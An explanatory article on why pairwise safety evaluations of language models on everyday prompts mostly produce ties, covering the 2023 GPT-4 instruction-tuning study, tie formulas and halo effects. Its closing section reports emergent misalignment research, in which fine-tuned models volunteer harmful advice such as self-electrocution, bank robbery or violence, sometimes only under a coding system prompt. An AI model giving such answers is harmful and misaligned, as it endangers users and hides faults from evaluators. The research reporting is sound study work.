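# Why pairwise safety evaluations on benign prompts end in ties

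## The 2023 study in which most safety votes were ties

Researchers often compare two AI language models by showing a person, called a rater, both models' answers to the same request. In this pairwise comparison, the rater picks the better answer or declares a tie. Raters may judge quality in general or one property at a time. Two properties that matter for safety are honesty (whether the answer misleads anyone) and harmlessness (whether it could hurt anyone). On everyday requests, a tie is often the most common vote for honesty or harmlessness.

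A pairwise vote ranks two answers without scoring either. In Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024), by contrast, an evaluator scores each response separately, from 1 to 5 on a stated criterion.

*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2023), a short Microsoft Research paper marked as work in progress, shows the tie pattern clearly. The study mainly tested whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, was a better teacher for small models than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Raters also judged the small models on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and for both honesty and harmlessness, "tie" got more votes than either model. The small models are long out of date, but the design is still worth learning from because it is simple and the two small models are unusually well matched.

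### Two models with different teachers

After its initial training, a language model can continue text but may not do what a user asks. When Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave tasks to the original GPT-3 in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, it mostly produced irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Developers usually address this with instruction tuning, in which they train the model further on many instructions paired with suitable answers until it responds to new instructions in the same way.

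Writing those examples by hand is expensive, so Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks of their own and had GPT-3 write about 52,000 more. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford adapted this method in *Alpaca*. They used a stronger model, text-davinci-003 from the GPT-3.5 series, to generate 52,000 instructions with answers for under $500. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, on this data and called the result Alpaca.

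Peng and colleagues kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and replaced the answers. GPT-4 answered every instruction once, and the team tuned another copy of LLaMA 7B on the new answers, following Alpaca's training schedule. The two models therefore shared a starting point, instructions and schedule, so any difference between them should come from the teachers' answers. GPT-4's answers tended to be longer. Neither model had a separate stage of safety training, so any caution they had came from LLaMA's original training or from their teachers.

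### The criteria and the raters

The three questions for the raters go back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. These researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed to call an AI system aligned, meaning in keeping with human values, if it is helpful, honest and harmless. Peng and colleagues put the criteria this way:

- Helpfulness is "whether it helps humans achieve their goals". A model that answers questions accurately is helpful.
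- Honesty is "whether it provides true information" and admits to uncertainty where a user might otherwise be misled. A model that gives false information is not honest.
- Harmlessness is "whether it does not cause harm to humans". Hate speech and the promotion of violence are the examples of failure.

The short version leaves out much of the original. Under honesty, Askell and colleagues also wanted calibration (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and truthfulness about the model's own abilities. Under harmlessness, they wanted the model to recognize dangerous requests, such as help with building a bomb, even when disguised, and to refuse them politely. They also wanted care with sensitive advice, and they warned that people and cultures differ about what is harmful. Much of that list applies only when a user asks for something risky. The short version also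 counts accuracy under both helpfulness and honesty, so a rater who notices a factual error has reason to mark the answer down twice.

Peng and colleagues recruited their raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The rating form had five options. For the analysis, the authors merged the first two and the last two, which left a win for one model, a tie, and a win for the other.

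The paper does not state how many people rated each pair of answers. A single vote on each of the 252 instructions cannot produce the published figure of 54.12% for the winner on helpfulness, because 136 votes would be 53.97% and 137 would be 54.37%. Several raters probably judged each pair.

### The 252 instructions

Peng and colleagues reused a set of test questions that Wang and colleagues had made to test their own models. Wang and colleagues thought most existing test tasks served research purposes and leaned towards classification, and they wanted something closer to practical use. Some of the team brainstormed areas where a language model might be useful, including email, social media, productivity tools, entertainment and programming. They then wrote instructions for each area in varied styles and formats, and added an example input where the task needed one. The finished set had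 252 instructions with one example each.

Typical ones ask the model to:

- give students tips for keeping their nerves under control during a class presentation;
- list the pros and cons of a remote working policy;
- write a "user story" for Gmail, that is, an informal description of a software feature from the user's point of view.

Others ask for a road trip from San Diego to Los Angeles, or for the code for a light red colour on a web page. An answer to any of these seems unlikely to do much damage. The authors imagined these uses instead of drawing them from records of what people ask, so the set is a plausible picture of everyday use but not a sample of it.

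Wang and colleagues also wrote that many of the tasks could not "even be judged by normal crowdworkers", giving writing a program and translating formal logic into plain English as examples. So two of the people who had written the instructions rated the answers themselves, with a reference answer in front of them. Peng and colleagues had crowdworkers rate answers to the same instructions. That may be good enough for judging which answer is more helpful, but it is a bigger worry for honesty, because the rater has to know whether an answer is true.

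Taori and colleagues had already used the set for a blind pairwise comparison between Alpaca and its teacher, text-davinci-003, with five student authors as raters. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The Stanford team gave no count of ties and conceded that the evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity. Later the same 252 instructions made up almost a third of the 805-instruction test set in *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of openly available training data.

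### The votes

On helpfulness, the GPT-4-tuned model won 54.12% of the votes Peng and colleagues collected, Alpaca won 19.74%, and 26.14% were ties. Excluding ties, the GPT-4-tuned model won 73% of the votes.

Ties made up 58.10% of the votes on harmlessness and 42.61% of the votes on honesty, where they were still the largest of the three groups. If both questions drew the same number of votes, ties made up just over half of all votes across the two.

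The votes that were not ties leaned towards Alpaca, which Peng and colleagues described as "slightly superior" on both honesty and harmlessness. Raters still found the other model far more helpful.

The team ran a second comparison on the same instructions, this time between the GPT-4-tuned model and GPT-4 itself. The paper's pie charts give these shares of ties:

| Criterion | GPT-4-tuned model against Alpaca | GPT-4-tuned model against GPT-4 |
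|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 26.14% | 13.11% |
| Honesty | 42.61% | 24.64% |
| Harmlessness | 58.10% | 32.98% |

In both comparisons, ties were rarest on helpfulness and most common on harmlessness. But two thirds of the harmlessness votes against GPT-4 were decisive, while the same requests had mostly produced ties against Alpaca. The everyday nature of the requests therefore cannot fully explain the ties. The opposing model also matters, and some raters may have been voting on something other than harm.

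*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* calls the GPT-4-tuned model the clear winner on helpfulness. It reports the ties and Alpaca's slight lead on honesty and harmlessness but explains neither. From the second comparison, it concludes that the tuned model performed much like GPT-4 on all three criteria, and that learning from GPT-4's answers can bring a small model to "very comparable performance" on tasks it has not seen. The project page repeats the win on helpfulness and the similarity to GPT-4 but leaves out the honesty and harmlessness votes from the comparison with Alpaca.

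The paper reports no confidence intervals, so readers cannot tell whether Alpaca's slight lead is more than chance, or how large a difference 252 instructions could have missed. The crowdworkers' votes are also the paper's only evidence on honesty or harmlessness. GPT-4 served as a judge model, an AI model that stands in for a human rater, but it scored the general quality of answers to 80 other questions. A further test measured how far the models' wording overlapped with reference answers.

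Taori and colleagues listed false statements, toxic language and stereotypes among Alpaca's known problems. It seemed to them that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, when asked for the capital of Tanzania, it named Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. The team wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures and that the model was not ready for general use. They later took down the public demo because of its cost and the weakness of their content filters. A tie between Alpaca and another model on harmlessness therefore did not show that either was harmless.

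### Benign, targeted and adversarial prompts

The choice of prompts, the requests a model receives, limits which faults a comparison can reveal. The 252 instructions are mostly benign prompts, meaning ordinary requests that neither ask for harm nor try to provoke it. A targeted prompt is built to expose one named behaviour, such as stating a falsehood or refusing a safe request. The question about Tanzania would work as a targeted prompt for falsehoods because it has a tempting wrong answer and a right one that anyone can look up. An adversarial prompt is written or selected because it is likely to make a model misbehave. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers tried to get a model to help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language, and judgments of helpfulness came from a separate task. Peng and colleagues asked their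 raters all three questions about responses to the same everyday requests. The ties might mean that the two models were about equally honest and equally harmless. They might also mean that requests such as tips for nervous students and user stories for Gmail could not reveal which model was safer.

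## What a tie vote records

A rater who votes "tie" may think that both answers are fine or that both are terrible, or may have no idea which is better. At least five situations lead to the same vote:

| Why the rater votes "tie" | Example | What it implies about the models |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are faultless | A user asks whether bleach and ammonia make a stronger cleaner, and both models warn of toxic gas. | Both did well on a request that a model could have got wrong. |
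| Both answers are equally bad | Both models name Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. | Both failed. |
| The difference is too small to notice | Two long answers on back pain differ in one line, about when to see a doctor. | One did slightly better, and a more careful rater might see it. |
| The rater cannot check the difference | Two answers explain a tax rule in opposite ways, and the rater does not know the rule. | At least one is wrong, but the vote gives no clue which. |
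| The criterion does not apply | The user wants the code for a light red colour, and the rater has to choose the less harmful answer. | Nothing about harmlessness. |

A tie vote can mean that both answers were faultless or equally bad, in which case the models performed alike on that prompt. Raters may also vote for a tie because they cannot check the answers, even if one is much better than the other.

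A tie can mean that each answer has advantages and that these cancel out. The rating guidelines in *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), a test of visual imagination in text-only models, also allow ties of this kind. They forbid a tie out of uncertainty when one answer has a clear advantage. That rule is reasonable, but raters cannot follow it if they lack the knowledge to see the advantage, for example when the answers differ on a tax rule they don't know.

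### Separate buttons

A rating form can separate some of these cases. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), raters chose "tie" for two equally good answers and "both bad / cannot judge" for two wrong answers or an item they could not judge reliably. The second option still combines pairs of wrong answers with items that raters could not judge reliably.

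Chatbot Arena is a public website where people write a prompt and compare answers from two anonymous models. In April 2023 it added a "both are bad" button alongside "tie". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed the same. The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one of the two answers. Individual voters also chose "both are bad" more often over time, so people had become harder to please. If one button had covered both verdicts, the tie rate would have risen, and the models might have seemed to be converging.

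Peng and colleagues' form had one middle option, so their published tie shares may include all five cases.

### Two formulas for ties

The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of pairwise comparisons, gives each competitor a positive number called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, A wins with probability a/(a + b). A competitor with strength 4 therefore beats one with strength 1 in 80% of comparisons. The model does not allow ties, but two classical extensions add them.

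In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper modeled ties as a result of limited perception. In their model, a judge perceives the difference between two competitors with some random error, and declares a tie if the perceived difference is below a "threshold of sensory perception" (quoted in Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*). On a scale of log strengths, this threshold is the logarithm of a constant, ν (nu).

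R. R. Davidson, in 1970, started from a rule about choice: wins for A and wins for B should stay in the ratio a to b, however many ties there are. Davidson then made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is the square root of their product. The formulas are:

| Outcome | Rao and Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | a/(a + νb) | a/(a + b + ν√(ab)) |
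| B wins | b/(b + νa) | b/(a + b + ν√(ab)) |
| Tie | (ν² − 1)ab/((a + νb)(b + νa)) | ν√(ab)/(a + b + ν√(ab)) |

The two constants are on different scales. The probability of a tie is zero at ν = 1 in Rao and Kupper's formula and at ν = 0 in Davidson's.

Suppose that equally strong competitors tie half the time. That requires ν = 3 in Rao and Kupper's formula and ν = 2 in Davidson's. If A is four times as strong as B, with a = 4 and b = 1, Davidson's probability of a tie is 2√4/(4 + 1 + 2√4) = 4/9, or 44%. Rao and Kupper's is (8 × 4)/(7 × 13) = 32/91, or 35%. In both models, ties are most likely between equals and become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

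Both formulas contain only the two strengths and ν, and *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that Davidson's ν is the same for all competitors. Because neither formula has a term for the prompt, a request for tips for a nervous student and a request for help with a bank robbery would have the same chance of ending in a tie.

Davidson's formula can mislead badly when many ties come from prompts that give neither model an opening to do harm. Suppose that 90% of the prompts in a test are like this, so raters always vote "tie" on them, and that model A wins four times out of five on the other 10%, with model B winning the rest. The votes will be 90% ties, 8% wins for A and 2% wins for B. The formula fits these shares perfectly if A's strength is four times B's and the tie parameter ν is 22.5. But with only one pair of models, it can fit any three shares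 perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the formula. Taken literally, such a high ν means that raters can hardly ever tell the answers apart. On a new test with only the risky prompts, the formula would still predict 90% ties, but there would be none.

### One constant is not enough

The constant in Davidson's formula, ν, changes even when only the question put to the rater changes. It equals the share of ties divided by the geometric mean of the two shares of wins. For Peng and colleagues' two small models, given the same instructions, ν comes to about 0.8 on helpfulness and roughly 2.8 or more on harmlessness.

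Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, found an even wider spread. Their trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers, mostly to everyday requests, on five criteria. They voted "tie" in these shares of comparisons:

| Criterion | Ties |
|---|---|
| Safety (which answer is less harmful) | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness | 72.4% |
| Relevance | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 38.4% |
| Overall quality | 13.8% |

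The annotators preferred one answer overall in 86% of cases. The same annotators judged the same answers on safety, so a general inability to tell answers apart cannot explain the safety ties.

A single constant also does not suit every pair of models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted both formulas to 1.37 million Arena comparisons among 129 models, of which 20.4% were ties. With a single ν, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. When ν could differ between pairs, as a combination of separate contributions from each model, the errors fell by two orders of magnitude. So some pairs of models tie more often than their strengths would suggest. The improved version still has no term for the prompt.

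### Easy prompts or equal models

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that a tie is usually due more to an easy question than to two equally good models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, they tested this on three sets of Arena comparisons, in which 30–40% of the votes were ties.

Their first test used four rating systems like those used in chess. These systems adjust two models' ratings after each comparison, moving them closer together after a tie. When the team skipped the adjustments for ties, the systems predicted the next results 0.5% to 3% better in relative terms, even though those results still included ties. Skipping the same number of adjustments at random made no difference. The gain is small, but if ties were good evidence of equal ability, ignoring them should have made the predictions worse.

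For the second test, GPT-4.1 rated the queries in 3,000 comparisons from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on those rated 0 for subjectivity. Tang and colleagues' explanation is that almost any model can answer a very easy query, and that a highly objective one has an exact answer that both models can find. Intermediate ratings made no significant difference, but the most subjective queries produced fewer ties.

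The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected the rate of ties. Across the 106,000 comparisons in the largest dataset, ties were about equally common at every gap size except the widest tenth of gaps, where they were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely.

A ratio of 1.37 is modest. If 35% of other comparisons end in a tie, then 48% of those on the easiest queries do, so voters still picked a winner about half the time. But they were voting on general quality, and even on an easy question one answer can be clearer or friendlier than the other.

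Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that closely matched models tied more often, which seems to contradict Tang and colleagues on the gap between models. Lee took pairs of Arena models with at least 200 decisive votes and compared each pair's tie rate with its preference margin, the winner's share of decisive votes minus 50%. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all these pairs and 21.1% among those with a margin of ten points or less. The correlation between tie rate and margin across all pairs was −0.575.

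Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things. Lee compared pairs of models. Almost every vote on a pair came from a different prompt, so the effects of individual prompts average out and only the differences between pairs remain. Tang and colleagues looked at single comparisons, where the prompt can make a visible difference. Both effects can exist together. An easy prompt can make a tie more likely for any two models, and closely matched models can still tie more often than mismatched ones.

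That cannot be the whole answer, because Tang and colleagues also averaged over thousands of comparisons at each size of gap and still found almost no link between the gap and the tie rate. The size of the gaps probably matters too. In Davidson's formula, the tie rate barely falls when models are moderately unequal. If equals tie 35% of the time, models that split the decisive votes two to one should tie 34% of the time, and those that split them four to one, 30%. The formula therefore predicts a weak link unless the gaps are wide. They were wide in Lee's main sample, where the stronger model in the median pair won 82% of the decisive votes.

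The two studies may also have counted different votes as ties. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Search Arena, a version of the site for models that can search the web, users voted "tie" in 20.5% of single-turn comparisons and called both answers bad in another 11.4%. Tang and colleagues probably counted both kinds, since one of their datasets came from Search Arena and only the sum falls in their range of 30–40%. Voters call both answers bad when even the better one is poor, however far apart the two are, so including these votes would weaken any link between ties and the gap.

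Lee's evidence is also weaker than the correlation suggests. The main sample had 34 pairs of models, and only six had a margin of ten points or less. Close models do seem to tie somewhat more often, as both classical formulas assume. But Tang and colleagues' results on easy and objective queries are evidence against leaving out the prompt, and Lee's data doesn't contradict them.

### Forbidding ties

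If ties hide real differences, an obvious remedy is to remove the tie option and make raters choose. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides the best evidence that ties do hide differences, though its raters were judge models, not people. In the main experiment, GPT-5 scored answers to Arena prompts one at a time, from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, so 59.8% of a set of 7,000 pairs tied. When GPT-5 saw both answers side by side and could reply "A", "B" or "tie", ties fell to 3.9%.

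In 3,662 of these pairs, the scores had tied although the study's reference labels favoured one answer. The side-by-side judge picked a winner in 97.9% of them, and its accuracy was 78.5%. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the reference labels were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. In many of the ties, therefore, the same judge could recover a preference that was missing from its scores.

This is good evidence against coarse scores but weaker support for forbidding ties. The judge could still answer "tie" in the side-by-side format, so Landesberg did not test a forced choice. The 78.5% also covers only pairs in which the reference labels had a winner. In the study's main benchmark, those labels tied on 16.1% of pairs, so a judge that ties on 3.9% is probably naming some winners where the labels have none. The advantage also did not always carry over to harder tasks. When the judge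 had to find the best of four answers on a strict budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) sensibly treats a judge model's tie as a mistake, which it calls "resolution loss", when people agree that one answer is better. In one set of 100 question-answering pairs, two annotators independently preferred the same answer in 91, so a judge that called those pairs ties missed a difference that both annotators saw.

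People often agree that neither answer is better on harmlessness. A rater with no tie button may then choose at random. In the invented test above, where only 10% of the prompts were risky, A won 80% of the decisive votes. If raters toss a coin on the other 90%, A's share of all votes drops to 53%. The difference between the models is the same, but it is much harder to detect. Lee's rule that the number of votes needed grows with the inverse square of the margin implies that the test would need about ten times as many prompts than if ties were recorded.

 

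The other possibility is that raters pick the answer they like better. Adding more raters does not remove this bias. In at least 80.8% of the comparisons by Mikhailov and colleagues, the annotators saw no difference in safety but did have an overall favourite. If they had been unable to vote "tie" on safety, many would presumably have chosen that favourite. The rater instructions in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* similarly let length, fluency, politeness and formatting count once two answers were otherwise tied.

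A forced choice might have reversed Alpaca's slight lead on harmlessness in Peng and colleagues' comparison. If the raters who saw no difference in harm had voted for the more helpful answer, the GPT-4-tuned model would probably have been rated more harmless.

Rao and Kupper objected in 1967 that a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" votes. If evaluators are forced to choose, that information is never collected. Forcing a choice makes sense when there is independent reason to think one answer is better. Otherwise, separate buttons for "both good", "both bad", "cannot tell" and "does not apply" would be more useful.

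### Tie rates depend on who judges

Judge models declare far fewer ties than people do, even when they have the option. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same 5,103 Search Arena comparisons that users had judged. Users called 31.9% of them ties, counting both kinds of tie, while GPT-4.1 called 4.25% ties. Part of the difference may come from GPT-4.1's instructions, which described a tie narrowly as two answers that cite the same sources and offer nearly identical information.

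Mikhailov and colleagues compared the verdicts of twelve judge models with those of their annotators. Their measure gives the three possible verdicts equal weight, however rare each one is, which heavily penalizes a judge that always answers "tie". Even so, eight of the twelve models scored lower on safety than a rule that always gives that answer. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tested judge models on web development, every judge's agreement with the human verdicts rose substantially when the researchers excluded ties.

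Annotators also differ from one another. For the six languages other than English, Mikhailov and colleagues used translations of the same 20 instructions, and the annotators used the same criteria. Yet ties on truthfulness ranged from 28.0% in Yoruba to 98.8% in Spanish, and ties on naturalness from 2.5% in Hindi to 95.1% in French. The answers differed too, and models may well make more mistakes in Yoruba than in Spanish. But the project had only 15 annotators for seven languages, so the habits of two or three people could largely determine a language's tie rate. Between studies, ties on harm rose from 58% of the votes in 2023 to 94.6% in *PRIMEAPE*, and some of that difference may also come from the raters rather than the models.

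## Harmlessness when neither answer could do harm

When two models both give a nervous student sensible tips for a class presentation, a conscientious rater votes for a tie on harmlessness. If most requests in a test are like this, most harmlessness votes should be ties whichever models take part. The full argument has four steps:

1. A model rarely gives a harmful answer unless the request, or the user's situation, leaves room for harm.
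2. Benign test sets contain few requests that leave such room.
3. Each model's harm rate on these sets, meaning the share of its answers that a stated rule counts as harmful, is therefore close to zero.
4. Raters prefer one answer on harmlessness only if the other answer is harmful, so nearly all of their votes are ties.

This is a ceiling effect. Almost every answer gets the best possible verdict, so the verdicts contain little information about which model is safer.

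### How many decisive votes harm can explain

Let p be model A's harm rate and q be model B's. If step 4 is right, a vote for B requires a harmful answer from A, so B's share of the votes cannot exceed p. For the same reason, A's share cannot exceed q. Votes for either model therefore make up at most p + q of the total, and ties make up at least 1 − p − q.

This limit holds whether or not the two models fail on the same prompts. If both fail on a share r of the prompts and raters call two harmful answers a tie, the share of decisive votes drops to p + q − 2r.

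If two models each give harmful answers to 1% of the prompts, at least 98% of the votes are ties. In a test with 252 prompts, each model would give two or three harmful answers, and at most about five votes would not be ties. The tie rate would also be 98% if model A gave harmful answers to 2% of the prompts and model B gave none. Two equally harmful models can therefore have the same tie rate as a pair in which only one is ever harmful, and the results would differ only in which model the few remaining votes favor.

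A harm rate below 1% is realistic for ordinary tasks. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions, most of them written by models of that time. The crowdworkers answered yes or no to whether each text was unsafe, harmful or likely to offend. The researchers took the most common of four answers for each text, so one mistaken answer rarely changed the result. Fewer than 1% of the texts were judged to have this fault.

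### Why so many votes were decisive in 2023

By this argument, nearly all the harmlessness votes that Peng and colleagues collected should have been ties. But only 58% were ties when they compared the GPT-4-tuned model with Alpaca, and only 33% when they compared it with GPT-4 on the same instructions. In the second comparison, GPT-4 received 35.36% of the votes and the tuned model 31.66%. If all these votes had reflected harm, the tuned model would have given harmful answers to at least 35% of the instructions and GPT-4 to at least 32%, which is hard to believe for requests for colour codes and user stories.

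It is more likely that step 4 failed and most raters who picked a winner were voting on something other than harm. This is an inference from the totals, but the margin is large. If each model's harm rate was 1%, harm can explain at most two percentage points of decisive votes. The other 95% of the decisive votes against Alpaca, and 97% of those against GPT-4, must have had other causes. Even with harm rates of 5%, about three quarters of the decisive votes against Alpaca would remain unexplained.

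A rater might reasonably call one answer safer even when neither is harmful in any serious sense, for example if the other suggests that the nervous student have a glass of wine beforehand. Some of the 2023 votes may well have been like this. But the trained annotators in *PRIMEAPE* could also have voted on such slight differences, and they saw no difference in safety in 94.6% of comparisons.

Careless rating probably contributed to the decisive votes on harmlessness. A worker who clicks at random on the five-option form votes for a tie a fifth of the time. In the comparison with GPT-4, only 13.11% of the helpfulness votes were ties, so random clicks cannot have made up more than about 66% of those votes. The same share of random clicks on harmlessness would produce decisive votes equal to 52% of the total, compared with the actual 67%. This calculation assumes that careless workers spread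 their clicks evenly and are equally careless on both questions. It also strongly favors the carelessness explanation, because it counts every helpfulness tie as a random click.

Another possibility is that raters' views on helpfulness influenced their votes on harmlessness. When GPT-4 replaced Alpaca, the share of ties fell by between 42% and 50% on all three criteria. Such similar drops suggest a common cause that made raters more willing to pick a winner on any criterion.

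Spillover cannot be the whole explanation either. Against Alpaca, the GPT-4-tuned model won 73% of the decisive votes on helpfulness but slightly fewer than half of those on harmlessness. If some raters repeated their helpfulness vote, others must have leaned towards Alpaca for a different reason. One possible reason is style, since the tuned model may have picked up GPT-4's habit of writing longer answers, which would have given raters more sentences to object to.

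### Halo effects between criteria

Psychologists call this kind of spillover the halo effect, which *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) defines as the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes. Research on it in human ratings goes back at least to Edward Thorndike in 1920.

Hosking and colleagues tested this on AI-generated text. Some of their raters saw two outputs from the same model, one of which answered a different request. The instructions asked raters to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the mismatch should not have affected that judgment. Raters rightly marked the mismatched outputs down for relevance, but they also called them less factual and more self-contradictory. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a quick overall opinion and then expected to find errors in the answers they disliked.

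The halo effect did not extend to repetition, refusal or formatting, where the mismatched outputs did no worse. Those faults are easy to see, whereas factual errors take effort to check, so it is tempting to rely on an overall impression instead. Harmlessness on an everyday request may be similar, because the text gives the rater no evidence for judging it. Applying the finding to harmlessness is an extrapolation, as the experiment did not test pairwise votes on it.

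Some evaluations deliberately let helpfulness affect harmlessness judgments. For *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers compare models on harmlessness and told them to penalize evasiveness when both responses were harmless. One model, which was not trained for helpfulness, became less helpful as training went on, and this hurt its harmlessness results. The instruction makes sense if the aim is to find a good assistant, but on benign prompts, where both answers are nearly always harmless, it turns a vote for the "less harmful" answer into a vote about helpfulness.

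Judge models have a similar problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve models score 2,377 student essays. When a model scored several aspects of an essay in one reply, a common impression of the essay influenced all the scores. Asking about each aspect in a separate call halved this halo effect. It is still unclear whether the effect is stronger in models than in trained people, because Sunkavalli's two comparisons with human raters had conflicting results. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a judge model's verdict on one criterion changes when the other criteria on its list change, even though the response stays the same.

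Asking separate questions seems to help with human raters too. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods for generated text, human ratings on different criteria become less correlated when researchers collect them in separate tasks. This costs more because each criterion needs its own round of rating. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows the same advice in its main runs, where its judge models take one criterion at a time. Asking about harmlessness separately would probably produce more ties on benign prompts, which would be an improvement.

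### Innocent questions with dangerous answers

Even if raters voted only on harm, benign prompts may not always produce ties, because some answers to them can do harm. A parent might ask how much paracetamol to give a small child, or a retired couple might ask whether to put their savings into a single share. Neither request is harmful, but a wrong answer could injure the child or cost the couple their savings, and a needless refusal could leave them without help.

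Peng and colleagues illustrated harm with hate speech and the promotion of violence, so raters may not record failures such as a wrong dose as harm. They might instead mark down a wrong dose for honesty, since it is also a false statement, or miss it altogether.

Users may also mention a danger only in passing. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested models with 44 prompts. Four came from vulnerable users, such as someone who thinks she is pregnant and says the father has stopped replying. Others asked for help with a hangover or about scuba diving without training. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave answers that counted as misaligned 7% of the time. Its failures were mostly of a few kinds, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user.

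*Harmful misguidance*, a benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, measures whether models warn users who describe risky behaviour. Seven older models on its leaderboard, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have overall scores between 92.66% and 96.84%. If these scores are shares of acceptable answers, the models failed on roughly 3% to 7% of prompts. Comparing the best with the worst of the seven should then produce at least 89% ties, even though the prompts are built around danger.

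On an everyday test set, the effect would be much smaller. If one request in twenty had a dangerous wrong answer, and a model gave that answer to 7% of those requests, these failures would add only 0.35 percentage points to its harm rate. Such cases are a good reason to care about harm on innocent questions, but they barely weaken the prediction that most votes will be ties.

### Models that volunteer harm

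A more serious exception is a model that gives harmful answers when nothing in the request calls for them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. It told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. A model trained on secure code did not behave this way.

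The rate depended heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that it was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected afterwards for their interesting results, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Either rate could show up in a pairwise comparison. If the other model never gave such answers, and raters voted only on harm, it would win 6% to 20% of the harmlessness votes and lose none. The other 80% to 94% would still be ties, so someone who looked only at the tie rate could easily miss the problem. They would see it if they checked the decisive votes, which would all go to the other model.

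Wang and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Training on wrong advice in each area produced broad misalignment, while training on correct advice on the same topics did not. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model trained on wrong advice about cars began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding models for incorrect answers.

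Later replications had more mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and twelve open models on insecure code, then gave them 240 neutral sentence openings to complete. After training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would" with "end the friendship". After training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them. GPT-4o also showed the effect, but only two of the twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that stopping training early usually prevented the problem while preserving most of what the model had learned about the task.

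Model size may explain much of the disagreement between studies. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in all four model families it tested. The two open models among them had 235 and 397 billion parameters. The training data also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) used three other datasets and found the effect in all four of its models, at rates from 16.67% to 35%.

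Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced the phenomenon in a model with only 14 billion parameters by training it on risky financial advice. They are sceptical about how robust it is. In their first experiments, a little training on good advice seemed to cure the model permanently, but this apparent resistance disappeared once the good and bad answers were similar in length.

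Rao and colleagues tried a standard set of harmful requests as well as eight benign questions, and the answers to the harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment. They concluded that emergent misalignment mainly affects answers to benign questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged. A test with only adversarial prompts could therefore miss a fault that benign questions reveal.

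Innocuous questions can also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports on models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers. The models looked fine on the standard questions, but misaligned answers returned when a system prompt about coding preceded the same questions. These answers became more common as the share of insecure code in the training data rose.

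Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report the newest and broadest measurements in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained each of eight open models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them on 3,202 prompts. Where possible, they also trained a second copy on good answers to the same requests, and these copies showed almost no increase in misbehaviour. They also found that models with the same rate on the original eight questions could misbehave in very different ways.

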